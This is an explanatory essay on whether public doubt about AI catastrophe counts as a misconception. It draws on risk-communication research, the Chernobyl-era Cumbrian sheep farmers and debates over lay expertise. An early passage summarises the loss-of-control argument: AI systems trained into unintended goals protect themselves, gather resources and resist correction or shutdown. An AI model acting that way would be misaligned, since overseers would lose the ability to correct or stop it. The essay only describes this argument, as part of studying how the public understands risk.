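# Lay skepticism about AI catastrophe as misconception or legitimate knowledge

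## What does it mean to call doubt about AI catastrophe a misconception?

Lay skepticism about AI catastrophe is doubt, among people without professional expertise in artificial intelligence (AI), that such a catastrophe is likely or near, or that the people who warn of it sincerely fear it. AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control or welfare, caused by AI. A doubter might say, "They only say it could kill us to sell it." Researchers who study how the public understands hazards often compare lay beliefs with expert beliefs and call the differences misconceptions. By that standard, the doubter's statement is an error that should be corrected.

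A researcher could classify the sentence as a remark about AI or as a judgement about the companies giving the warning. As a remark about AI, it looks like ignorance, because the speaker gives no sign of having met the argument that AI could kill people, and treats as sales talk a worry that academic scientists share with company executives. But the speaker also thinks that AI companies profit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, and that they would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real. If so, hearing the warning gives a listener little reason to believe it. People reason this way about car dealers without knowing how a gearbox works. The judgement may still be mistaken, since the companies may mean what they say and a self-interested warning can be true, but teaching the speaker about machine learning would not correct that mistake.

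### What the warning claims

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes it at the start of a survey of 111 AI experts. The statement gives no argument, but the argument behind it is roughly as follows.

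Developers build systems that are more capable than people at the work that power depends on, such as research, planning and persuasion. They do not write a system's goals line by line but shape its behaviour through training, which can leave it with goals that neither they nor anyone else wanted. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable system would tend to protect itself and gather more of them. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. People then find that they can no longer correct the system or switch it off. The scenario could end in human extinction or permanent subordination.

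The conclusion follows by this route only if every step holds, so a doubter needs to reject only one, as some experts do. Field found that AI experts fall into two camps, and those in the less worried camp tend to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn them off.

Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe that doesn't require an AI with divergent goals. A person could use a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%. The question covered harm of any size, so the figure is not an estimate of extinction risk, but it does indicate how much expert worry has nothing to do with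 machines that develop aims. The objection that "it's only a program, it doesn't want anything" therefore applies to loss of control but not to misuse.

### How a belief becomes a misconception

The word "misconception" has a technical sense in the mental-models approach, a method of risk communication that Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman (2002) set out in *Risk Communication*. They began from the rule, stated in the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, that a message should concentrate on what people "need to know but do not already". To apply it, a researcher has to find out both what there is to know and what people already believe.

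Researchers first draw an expert model, a map of what specialists believe about the hazard. It is an influence diagram, in which each node is a factor (such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air) and each arrow means that one factor affects another. *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* states that a message "must reflect expert understanding" if it is to have authority. The researchers then interview lay people, using open questions so that respondents describe the hazard in their own terms instead of choosing among prepared answers. In the next step, the gap analysis, the researchers code the transcripts against the diagram and list what people don't know or get wrong. A misconception is a lay belief that the coders mark as wrong because it conflicts with the expert model. A survey of a larger sample measures how common each gap is. Finally, the researchers write a message that addresses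 the gaps that matter most and test it on readers.

Climate change was one of the early subjects. Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate-Change*, interviewed lay people and found that they tended to confuse the greenhouse effect with the thinning of the ozone layer, a separate problem. In the survey that followed, *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) turned such interviews into a questionnaire and gave it to two groups of well-educated lay people. Few of them properly understood that any significant warming would come mainly from carbon dioxide. Confusion between the two problems went along with the belief that getting rid of spray cans would do a great deal to reduce global warming. In an expert model, carbon dioxide is the main cause of warming, so a coder has good reason to mark the spray-can belief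 as a misconception.

The label was fair and useful. Ann Bostrom returned to the case in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), a review of how experts and lay people judge risk, and pointed out that misconceptions lead people to support measures that do not work. Her other main example was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil. Some people believed that exposure came mostly from industrial or mining waste. A householder who believes that and lives far from such waste has no reason to test the basement. In both cases, experts knew a measurable fact about the physical world, and people who did not know it were liable to misdirect their effort.

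Messages developed with the mental models approach also seem to help, although the evidence is thinner than the method's reputation suggests. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review with searches from February 2014, found more than 100 empirical papers that used the approach, but only 12 that went on to write a message and test it. All 12 reported some benefit, and only five reported random assignment. The review also notes a bias that is hard to avoid, because the same researchers usually wrote both the message and the quiz, and people who have read a leaflet will do well on questions about its contents. The most persuasive result did not depend on a quiz. Downs and colleagues made a video about sexually transmitted disease for young women. Those who saw it knew no more afterwards than those who got a book or a brochure, but women in the comparison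 group were twice as likely to have an infection on clinical testing.

A person can have a misconception and still reach the right overall conclusion. The people whom Bostrom and colleagues interviewed about the climate misunderstood the mechanism of global warming, but they correctly regarded it as bad and highly likely, and many thought that it had already begun. Similarly, somebody may wrongly think that a chatbot looks its answers up in a database and still be right that AI catastrophe is unlikely. Correcting that belief would not settle the disagreement about catastrophe.

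Bostrom wrote that it is "not always easy to distinguish between misconceptions and disagreements". Her example was people who say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under a power line. Very strong fields do produce sensations, so this might be a dispute about circumstances. But people hardly ever encounter fields that strong in daily life, so she concluded that the belief was probably a misconception. Her conclusion rested on an independent fact about field strengths. An expert model of AI catastrophe has far fewer such facts to draw on, because the event has not happened and the model would consist largely of what specialists think would happen.

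Researchers already do something like gap analysis for everyday AI harms. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, each illustrating a way such systems fail, for instance by making things up. Eight experts in responsible AI judged which failure each scenario showed, and 960 people in the United States then answered questions about the scenarios. Participants readily recognised failures that appear in a chatbot's output but were often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data. Li and colleagues propose using these gaps to design AI literacy programmes. Even though the scenarios drew on reported incidents, the team had to revise its answer key after hearing from the experts, reclassifying two scenarios and accepting additional plausible answers for four more.

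Nobody appears to have published a full mental-models study of AI catastrophe. Public understanding of the subject "remains an emerging area of study", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The diagram in such a study would probably have nodes for capability, goals, control and misuse, but none for the motives of the person who issues the warning. A coder would probably mark the doubter's sentence as off the subject, or count the doubter among those who have never heard of loss of control. Either way, the doubter's judgement about the source would be missing from the data.

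That would be a loss, because the position of the person giving a warning can matter. Bostrom cites work by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, who found that university scientists tended to see more risk in nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists who worked as business consultants. Experts' risk estimates may therefore vary with who employs them. But the scientists closer to business saw less danger, which is the opposite of what the doubter suspects of AI companies and should make the doubter hesitate.

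### The deficit model, and why listening does not remove the benchmark

The deficit model is the assumption that public doubt about science comes from lack of knowledge and would end with more information. Nerlich (2017) traces the history of the term back to a 1988 article by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne, which described a conventional view that the whole difficulty is "getting the public to understand the contents of science". Wynne, a sociologist, later studied Cumbrian sheep farmers and found that they had practical knowledge that government scientists lacked. On the deficit model, the way to end doubt about AI catastrophe is to explain instrumental convergence to more people.

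Researchers can reason this way even when the doubters are experts. Field found that the least concerned AI experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and concluded that communication should begin by explaining basic concepts. That may be right, but the survey measured concern and familiarity at the same time, so the lack of concern could instead explain the unfamiliarity. People who think a danger is unreal have little reason to read about it.

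The mental-models approach differs from the deficit model in that its practitioners listen to people before they write anything. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, hold that risk communication "requires dialogue", because nobody can know what information people need without talking to them. Interviews can reveal that people already know what the experts were about to tell them. The approach also aims to help readers make better decisions, whatever they then feel about science. Practitioners have noticed that information can do harm. Bostrom warned that a message that makes a danger vivid without explaining how to control it may produce only worry.

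The expert model is still the benchmark. The reviewers of the approach list among its assumptions that this model is technically more accurate than the public's. The procedure doesn't require researchers to redraw the diagram when a respondent disagrees with it, so the interviews mainly determine which corrections go into the leaflet. Recent work on AI also combines dialogue with an expert benchmark. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) recommends both two-way communication and strategies "to better align public perception with expert evaluations". The public there usually sees more risk than the experts do, so alignment means reassuring people. Applying the same expert standard to people who doubt AI catastrophe would mean alarming them.

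Whether that is objectionable depends on how good the standard is for the subject. For radon in houses it was very good. Undark's *To Sway Skeptics, First Listen* (2018) quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic, who concluded from his research on risk perception that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions", and added that experts use the same mental shortcuts as the public and are prone to similar errors. His conclusion doesn't identify which parts of a given attitude are wise, and finding out requires knowing what the person is denying.

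### Five things a doubter may deny

People who say they do not believe in AI catastrophe may be denying any of at least five things. The remarks in the table are invented, but an interviewer could easily hear similar ones.

| What the doubter denies | How it might sound | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is possible | "It's a program. It can't want anything." | How AI systems work and act, and what people could do with them |
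| Catastrophe is likely | "Somebody is always predicting the end of the world." | Past predictions, and how far AI resembles those cases |
| Catastrophe is near | "Maybe in two hundred years." | The pace of AI progress |
| The warners are sincere | "They only say it to sell it." | What the warners gain, and what they have given up |
| The proposed remedies are right | "Those rules would just protect the big firms." | Who would benefit from the rules, and whether they would work |

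Someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible must also think it is neither likely nor near. Few other inferences from one row to another are valid. A person can think the danger is real and the companies' talk of it is cynical. Another can accept all of the 2023 statement but oppose every law its signatories have asked for. A third can think catastrophe is likely eventually but too distant to spend money on now.

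In conversation, people shift from one kind of doubt to another. Someone who says that AI companies warn of catastrophe only to sell AI is denying the companies' sincerity, but leaves the hearer to conclude that the danger is small. That conclusion follows only if the companies' word was the main reason to believe in the danger. This may be true for someone who has heard of AI risk only from company executives on the news, but it is false for someone who has read the arguments of independent scientists.

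A survey can miss one of these denials. Field drew nine belief statements from 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates presented AI experts with the standard arguments for AI risk and asked for their reactions. The statements cover distance in time ("AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about"), whether AIs will be mere tools, whether people overstate the risks, and whether safety work wastes time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. None of the statements concerns the honesty of the people giving the warning. That is reasonable in a survey of specialists, who were reacting to an argument and could weigh it directly. But a survey of lay people that used the same list would not capture doubt that starts with distrust of the people giving the warning.

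The expert benchmark also fits some of the five denials better than others. AI researchers know far more than most people about how the systems work, so a false belief about that can be a misconception in the ordinary sense, as in the spray can example. Judging how likely or how near a catastrophe is requires forecasting, and skill at building a system doesn't imply skill at predicting its effects on the world. Someone who has spent a career in sales or politics may judge sincerity as well as a computer scientist. Judgments about remedies involve values as well as facts. Evidence that overturns one of these denials may leave the others untouched, so the following sections treat them separately.

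## What did the Cumbrian sheep farmers know that the scientists did not?

The Cumbrian sheep farmers understood hill sheep far better than the government's scientists did, and they had good reasons to distrust some of the institutions they dealt with. But as far as the published interviews show, none of them spotted the scientists' most important mistake, and some blamed the wrong nuclear site for their trouble.

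The farms lie in the Lake District, in north-west England, below high open hillsides that local people call fells. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on more than 50 taped interviews that Wynne and two colleagues held with farmers, farmers' wives, scientists, ministry officials and others. *¿Pueden las ovejas pastar seguras?* (Wynne, 2004), the Spanish translation of a chapter first published in the mid-1990s, covers the science in more detail. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reviews the whole affair. Anne Nisbet is a radiation-protection scientist who helped to look for alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s, so she writes from the experts' side.

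### A three-week ban

A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. In the first week of May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the cloud and onto the British uplands. The government said there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), above the British limit of 1,000. On 20 June ministers banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and Scotland followed on 24 June. The ban was meant to last three weeks, but on 24 July the government extended it indefinitely.

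A three-week ban would have cost the farmers little, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August, but an open-ended ban could ruin them. Lamb sales are a hill farm's only significant income of the year, and the valleys don't have enough grass to feed unsold animals. So in August the government started a scheme called Mark and Release. Officials held a radiation counter against each live sheep and marked any animal over the limit with indelible paint. The farmer could then sell it, but nobody could slaughter it until it passed a later test. The price of painted sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought them cheaply, grazed them on clean grass until the caesium had gone, and often made a large profit.

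Nisbet's figures for the first restrictions add up to about 9,800 farms and 4.3 million sheep across the United Kingdom, roughly a fifth of the national flock. Wynne gives lower figures of over 4,000 farms in Britain and about 500 in Cumbria, while Nisbet gives 1,670 for England. Wynne may have been counting a narrower set of restrictions. Bellona (2003), an environmental organisation, gives the same 1,670 for Cumbria and a total of around 10,000, so the higher figures are probably safer.

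Within three months the restricted zone in Cumbria had shrunk to a crescent of about 150 farms, but progress then stalled. In 2003, by Bellona's count, 386 British farms were still under restriction, including nine in Cumbria with 11,500 sheep, and compensation had cost taxpayers an estimated £13 million. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012, nearly 26 years after ministers announced a three-week ban.

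By the time the restrictions ended, regulators had changed their test from how much caesium a kilogram of lamb contained to how much radiation someone who ate the lamb would receive, so the date doesn't mark when the caesium disappeared. After monitoring sheep in 2010 and 2011, they estimated that highly exposed consumers would receive no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual reference level of 1 millisievert. Nisbet writes that officials had kept the old limit "without question" long after the emergency for which it was suitable. The restrictions therefore lasted 26 years partly because caesium stayed in the soil and partly because officials kept the old limit.

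### Why the forecast failed

The three-week forecast combined a fact about sheep with an assumption about soil. Sheep excrete caesium, and the amount in their bodies halves every 20 days according to Wynne, or about every 12 days in lambs according to Nisbet. At either rate, a lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram that took in no more caesium would fall below 1,000 in a week or two. This part of the science was sound, and the lowland farmers who bought painted sheep made money from it.

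The assumption about soil came from research on lowland clay. There, rain deposits caesium on the grass, and the sheep eat some of it. More rain washes the rest into the ground, where clay minerals bind it. Plant roots can't take up bound caesium, so the new grass is clean and the sheep receive a single dose, which they excrete.

Caesium stays chemically mobile in the acid, peaty soil of the fells, so roots keep drawing it up into new grass, and sheep keep eating it, for years. A lamb on this pasture excretes caesium at the usual rate but takes in more each day, so the level in its body settles where intake balances excretion and does not fall much until the grass gets cleaner. According to Wynne, scientists had studied peaty soils before 1986 for physical properties such as erosion and depth of leaching, but not for chemical mobility. They applied the clay result to the hills without noticing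 that it was specific to clay, and took about two years to recognise the mistake.

Later work made the original estimate look even worse. *Chernobyl's legacy in food and water* (Smith, Comans and colleagues, 2000) proposed that even the binding of caesium in soil is partly reversible, so some of it keeps returning to circulation. The paper predicted that British restrictions would last another 10 to 15 years. Jim Smith explained in The Independent's *Chernobyl's risk to sheep may persist for 15 years* that scientists had known less at the time of the accident and had expected food to decontaminate faster.

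Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government, but that the physicists who dominated its advisory bodies ignored them. They said so only afterwards, and Wynne calls the question of who knew what "extremely complex". If the ecologists were right, the missing knowledge was already available within science and did not come from the farmers. The farmers knew that their land was peat, but none whom Wynne quotes says anything about what peat does to caesium.

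If someone had carried out a mental-models study in Cumbria in June 1986, the expert model would have shown caesium moving down into the soil and not coming back up. A farmer who said the trouble would last for years would have contradicted that model, and a coder would have recorded a misconception. The farmer would have been right about the duration, even if his reason was that he blamed the local nuclear plant.

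### Grass, straw and pens

The farmers knew how to run a hill farm. Their sheep roam open fells with no fences between farms. Lambs normally come down to better pasture in the small valley fields for about three weeks of fattening before sale. When a farmer sells twenty lambs, the next twenty get more grass and fatten faster. Farmers decide when to sell by weighing prices, disease, the state of the pasture, the condition of the ewes that must produce next year's lambs, and their need for cash. Nobody had written this down, and farmers learned it from the previous generation.

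Official advice repeatedly ran into it, with the results in this table.

| What officials advised or did | What the farmers objected | How the objection fared |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until their caesium falls | There is too little valley grass, and stripping it harms next year's lambs as well | Right. The government had to let contaminated lambs leave the hills |
| Feed the sheep on imported fodder, such as straw | Sheep do not eat straw | Plausible, but Wynne reports no test of it |
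| Hold on to the lambs, because the ban will soon end | Lambs lose condition and value if a farmer keeps them past the right moment | Right. The ban went on, and farmers who had waited missed the period for compensation |
| Treat a farm, or a whole valley, as one unit | Conditions and practices differ even within a farm | Right. The scientists' own readings varied over small distances |
| Fence sheep into plots to test a treatment for the soil | Hill sheep lose condition when penned | The sheep did lose weight, but the cause is in dispute |

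The advice about valley grass had a basis in radiology, since a lamb moved to clean pasture does lose its caesium quickly. The scientists' mistake was to assume there was enough of this pasture. Any hill farmer could have told them there was not, and one said that the grass would "be reduced to a desert in days".

The fencing dispute was over a trial of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. The peat lacked such clay, so the scientists spread different amounts on adjacent plots, fenced sheep into each, and compared the animals' caesium levels over time with those of sheep on untreated ground. The farmers said that sheep used to open fell would "waste" in pens, so nobody would learn much about normal sheep from the trial. Wynne reports that the scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the same reasons the farmers had given.

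Wynne's own notes complicate that account. When some of the researchers published their results in 1989, they acknowledged the weight loss but thought it might be a direct effect of the bentonite, and did not consider the fences. If penned sheep lost as much weight on untreated plots, the fences were probably to blame, but Wynne doesn't say whether they did. The farmers correctly predicted that the sheep would lose condition, and they may have been right about why, but it would be going too far to say that the trial proved their explanation.

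The farmers also learned by watching the scientists work. One described a monitoring session in which 13 or 14 sheep failed, and the official then tested them again and got the number down to three. "It makes you wonder a bit," the farmer said. He had noticed a real problem, since a counter held against a jumping sheep gives unsteady readings. But the testing was not worthless. In 1989 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas at slaughterhouses and, Nisbet reports, found none over the limit.

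By the late 1990s officials had begun to consult people before acting. In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board asked farmers, their union, landowners and conservation bodies about a list of alternatives to Mark and Release. These included compulsory use of improved pasture, clean feed for lambs, testing at markets, and capsules of Prussian Blue, a pigment that reduces the caesium a sheep absorbs from its gut. Farmers or one of the other groups objected to many of the options, for reasons such as cost, the environmental sensitivity of the land and the "organic" reputation of upland lamb, so Mark and Release stayed. The board by itself could have worked out the radiological effect of each option, but not whether it was practical on a hill farm.

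### Did the caesium come from Sellafield?

The crescent of farms that remained under restriction lay close to Sellafield, a huge complex for storing and reprocessing nuclear fuel, formerly called Windscale. In 1957 a reactor there caught fire and burned for days, spreading iodine and caesium over much the same hills. Farmers nearby had to pour away their milk for several weeks. The authorities kept much about the accident secret, and according to Wynne the fuller extent of the cover-up came out only after 1987. In 1990 a television programme revealed that, before the fire, the operators had let highly irradiated fuel lie in the air stream going up the chimney. Contamination from that period could later be blamed on the fire.

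So when officials announced that the new caesium came from Chernobyl, many farmers didn't believe them. One said people told him every week, "that didn't come from Russia lad!"

The scientists' case rested on the ratio between two forms of caesium. Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to halve, and caesium-134 about two. (Wynne mistakenly gives less than one year for the latter.) Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained about twice as much radioactivity from caesium-137 as from caesium-134. Material from Sellafield had usually been in storage for years, and much of its caesium-134 had decayed, so the ratio was nearer ten or twelve to one. Scientists found what they called the Chernobyl "fingerprint" on the fells and told public meetings, almost unanimously, that Sellafield was not to blame.

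The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from "other sources", including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 Windscale fire. The fingerprint hadn't been false, but a soil sample mixes caesium of different ages. If half the caesium-137 in a sample arrived in 1986 and the other half is so old that its caesium-134 has gone, the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 will be about four to one instead of two to one. The ratio can therefore distinguish new caesium from old, but it can't show how much of the old caesium came from the Windscale fire and how much from the bomb tests. Caesium-134 halved about fourteen times between 1957 and 1986, leaving practically none from either source.

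The farmers' suspicions need to be judged separately. Some said that the caesium came from Sellafield "and not from Chernobyl at all". They were wrong, because caesium-134 in those quantities had to be recent. Geography also counts against their claim, since 359 of the 386 farms still under restriction in 2003 were in Wales. Peat was enough to keep sheep contaminated for years, even without a reprocessing plant nearby.

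Other farmers believed there had been caesium on the fells before Chernobyl. "I still think it was here before," one said, adding that the experts "won't have it". He was right, and the ministry had overstated its case when it asserted that there was no significant contamination before 1986. The soil error strengthens his point, because if peat kept the Chernobyl caesium in circulation, it must have done the same with whatever had fallen earlier. It is still unproven how much of the older caesium came from Sellafield. One farmer's theory that the hot spots lay where steam from the plant's cooling towers struck the hillside is also unproven. Wynne notes that scientists accept that mist and low cloud can deposit radioactive material directly on high ground, but he cites no measurement of caesium in the steam.

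The farmers' most serious charge was that the authorities had known about the contamination all along and were waiting for something like Chernobyl to take the blame. When the farmers asked the ministry for measurements made on the fell tops before 1986, they received first a document containing only later data, then figures from the lowland coast. They reasoned that the ministry was either hiding its results or had never taken measurements there. Nisbet states that nobody had measured the nearby uplands, which makes neglect the more likely explanation. One farmer suspected that officials avoided testing so that no one could accuse them later. There is no direct evidence for that motive, but the complaint about the lack of testing was fair, because the government had almost 30 years after the 1957 fire to find out how caesium behaves in those hills.

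### How the farmers judged the experts

When interviewers asked sceptical farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many started talking about the 1957 fire. "At first we did not see this as an answer to the question," Wynne writes, but he then realised that it was. The farmers were explaining why they gave little weight to anything these institutions said about Sellafield, rather than disputing the gamma-ray measurements.

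The farmers' judgement about Sellafield is a separate finding from their knowledge of grass and pens. Their knowledge of valley grazing was factual, so a scientist could check it, learn it and put it into a plan. The judgement about Sellafield concerned how far to believe a source, given its past behaviour and what it stood to lose. Such a judgement can be reasonable and still lead to a false belief, as it did for the farmers who ruled out Chernobyl altogether. Distrust also served the farmers well when it led them to ask for the old measurements, which exposed a real gap in the official case. Someone who doubts an AI company's warning because of the company's past conduct is making the same kind of judgement about a source.

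The farmers had reasons besides the fire to distrust officials. In the 1970s, Wynne recounts, people living near Sellafield said that too many local children were getting leukaemia, and officials dismissed them. Health authorities then refused to release data to a researcher commissioned by environmental groups. After a television documentary in 1983, an official inquiry confirmed the excess but could not establish a cause. The plant's operators, inadvertently or not, had misled that inquiry about earlier discharges. Here too, the residents were right about the excess, but their explanation for it remained unproven.

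Scientists did further damage in 1986 by saying with great confidence that the fallout would have no effect, and then, just as confidently, that the restrictions would last three weeks. When they later said that Sellafield was not the source of the caesium, farmers could weigh the claim against two recent errors that nobody had admitted. Wynne considers this exaggerated certainty a major cause of the scientists' loss of credibility, including on the source of the caesium. It was also foreign to farmers, who plan every year around weather and prices they can't control. A local representative of the farmers' union remarked, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" Farmers saw scientists make rough choices about where to sample and struggle to establish a normal background level, but the official statements mentioned none of this.

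Nisbet agrees about the cause. She writes that officials gave false reassurances because they assumed lay people couldn't handle uncertainty. Her description of the first years draws heavily on Wynne, so it isn't fully independent support. But she adds detail about scientists the farmers did trust. The Institute of Terrestrial Ecology had a research station nearby, and its staff earned a reputation for plain speaking and for admitting what they did not know. Its early map of caesium on vegetation appeared in a newspaper in July 1986 after somebody had pressed its director not to publish. Farmers found these scientists more credible even though talking to them revealed how uncertain the science was. The staff were also neighbours and independent of the ministry, so their candour doesn't fully explain the farmers' trust. Still, people who were simply hostile to science would not have trusted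 some scientists more than others.

The farmers accused the government's scientists both of having known that the contamination would last and of being too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. Wynne argues that looking for consistent beliefs about science here is futile, since both accusations express the same threat to the farmers' identity as skilled people. That may explain why farmers felt drawn to both, but as claims about what happened in the summer of 1986 they conflict, and the evidence for ignorance is much better.

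In *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of a book that included the study, the biologist Lewis Wolpert accepted that the soil model had been false and that scientists had ignored good advice about the pens, but asked whether this was much more than "a typical local authority conflict". He also complained that nobody had interviewed the scientists, but Wynne's list of interviewees includes them. A better complaint would be that Wynne rarely says how many farmers held a given view. His "most" and "many" come from the farmers' own estimates or from his impression. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), took the case seriously but disputed how much it proves about lay people in general.

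Relations slowly improved, though distrust of central government persisted. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them, which Nisbet credits with restoring some of the farmers' dignity. Younger farmers, who had grown up with the restrictions, tended to see the testing as a "necessary evil" that kept customers buying lamb.

The farmers kept their suspicions of Sellafield largely private, and before 1986 a visitor might have concluded that they trusted it. They had largely stayed out of the 1977 public inquiry into its expansion, and many had relatives or neighbours who worked at the plant. Even after Chernobyl they refused to voice their suspicions to the media. "We can't argue with them," one told the interviewers, "but you can think your own ideas." Wynne noted that an ordinary attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows".

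## When does lay experience count as knowledge?

The Cumbrian farmers are a natural example for defenders of lay doubt about a technology, but what the example supports depends on why the farmers deserved a hearing. If it was because they had worked with hill sheep all their lives, the example supports consulting people whose work bears on the problem. If it was simply because they were citizens, it supports hearing any citizen's doubts about any hazard, including AI catastrophe. In 2002 the sociologists Collins and Evans defended the narrower reading, and Wynne was among those who objected.

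### Experts without certificates

As Collins and Evans tell the history, scholars in the 1950s and 1960s mostly took the authority of science for granted. From the early 1970s, a second wave of scholars showed that scientists settle disputes through ordinary social judgement as well as experiments, and that people without degrees sometimes know things scientists don't. Collins and Evans accepted these findings but complained that the second wave set no limit on who counts as an expert, which left no way to say whose advice about a reactor deserves extra weight. They called this the Problem of Extension, and proposed a "third wave" of research that would treat expertise as real and as something people acquire through experience, with or without a certificate.

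They classified expertise by reflecting on their own fieldwork. A sociologist who sets out to study physicists starts with no expertise in physics. After enough time among them, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, the ability to talk with physicists interestingly about their work and analyse how the field operates without being able to do the physics. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to add to the field itself.

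The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, and in some respects they knew more than the ministry's scientists. But they lacked interactional expertise in radiation science, so they could not put what they knew into terms the scientists would recognise. Two groups can combine their knowledge if only one of them learns to talk with the other, so the scientists could have learned from the farmers, but they seemed reluctant to try. Without that effort, Collins and Evans suggest, the farmers needed an intermediary, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself.

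Collins and Evans also credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, because the Sellafield plant had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War. This is doubtful, because nobody can see or smell caesium, and a farmer without a radiation counter could not have learned how it moved through peat, however long he had farmed there. The farmers' years on the land taught them about grazing sheep, but living close to a hazard teaches people about it only if they can observe what it does.

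Collins and Evans dropped the phrase "lay expertise", which they thought self-contradictory, and used "experience-based experts" instead. These experts are found in small specialist groups, not throughout the population. By the same standard, scientists count as members of the public outside their own specialism, so a prize-winning chemist who warns of AI catastrophe or dismisses it has no more authority on the subject than other laypeople.

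They separated expertise from rights with a thought experiment. Suppose that, just before the Chernobyl accident, a group of London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms as a weekend resort and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep and had an owner's right to be consulted, but only the farmers would have known about sheep. Owners can send a solicitor to speak for them, and an opinion poll can measure what residents want, but nobody can exercise a skill by proxy. By this reasoning, a poll that finds widespread doubt about AI catastrophe is evidence of what voters want from their government, but little evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

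The farmers' distrust of Sellafield was separate from their skill with sheep and their right of ownership. Collins and Evans call the ability to judge a claim by its source "discrimination", and nearly everyone has some of it. Most people know that cold fusion failed because they have picked up from the news that scientists as a body rejected it, although few could explain why. Martin Fleischmann, a founder of the field, understood it far better than they did and still believed in it. The farmers had a more specific ability, which came from years of dealing with one institution.

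### Who chooses the question?

Critics accused Wynne of romanticising the public. He first answered in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003), and restated his position in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008). He replied that he had never claimed that the public knows better than scientists, only that it knows "better than you think", and knows some relevant things better. His main complaint was that Collins and Evans assumed the public and the experts were giving different answers to the same question, when in his view the public often objects to the question itself.

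Governments have treated genetically modified crops as a matter of risk to health and the environment. A person might instead oppose the crops because a few firms would own the seed. Officials who consider only risk will mistake this objection for a false belief that the crops are dangerous, and will try to correct it with information about safety. Wynne argues that the deficit model survives this way even among officials who have renounced it, because if risk is the only issue, ignorance of risk is the only explanation left for dissent. The same could happen to someone who talks about jobs when an interviewer asks about extinction from AI. If a coder records that answer as a low estimate of extinction risk, the record leaves out the person's view of what ought to worry people.

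Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, also replied to Collins and Evans, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). Like Wynne, she objected that expertise cannot settle which questions experts should answer. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No Funeral Bells*, treat the choice of which facts matter as a value judgement. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff proposes that governments assess the unknown by asking how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, how harms and benefits are distributed, and what people can learn from experience. Citizens can contribute to all four questions without knowing physics.

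Her research on American courts suggests that lay people can sometimes go further. Collins and Evans quote her argument that legal proceedings can expose the commitments behind experts' disagreements well enough for lay people to evaluate them intelligently. They also describe a 1976 citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that considered whether the city's universities could do recombinant DNA research. The board's 12 members, all residents, heard both sides and allowed the research under conditions that broadly mirrored national guidelines. Participants widely thought it a success. The result is hard to interpret, because a board that ends up close to the official position may have judged well or added little. But the members had heard the evidence at length, unlike most people who answer surveys about AI.

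Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different tasks. Collins and Evans ask who can help find out whether the sheep are safe to eat, while Wynne asks who decided that this was the question to answer. Each accepts much of the other's position. Collins and Evans admit that specialists "may not have been given questions that correspond with public concerns", and they assign such matters to politics, where every citizen has a say. Wynne writes that all citizens may take part in deciding what a public issue is about, but denies that this qualifies them to settle specialist questions. Both sides agree that lay people without relevant experience cannot judge a technical claim.

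Collins and Evans still disagree with Wynne about whether the choice of question can be separated from the technical work. They concede that this may be impossible in practice but think an analyst can do it. Wynne answers that institutions build the choice into the science and then present the whole as science, so no political body ever debates it. He gives his best example in *Strife of Brian*, an interview with Antonsen and Nilsen (2013). Around 1980 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria published a study of the world's energy future, based on computer models with thousands of variables. It implied that the world needed a new nuclear power station every two days for 50 years. Wynne and Bill Keepin, who had worked in the institute's energy group, found that the models' complexity made no difference to the results, which anyone could have worked out from the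 starting assumptions with a pocket calculator. Those assumptions had not been validated.

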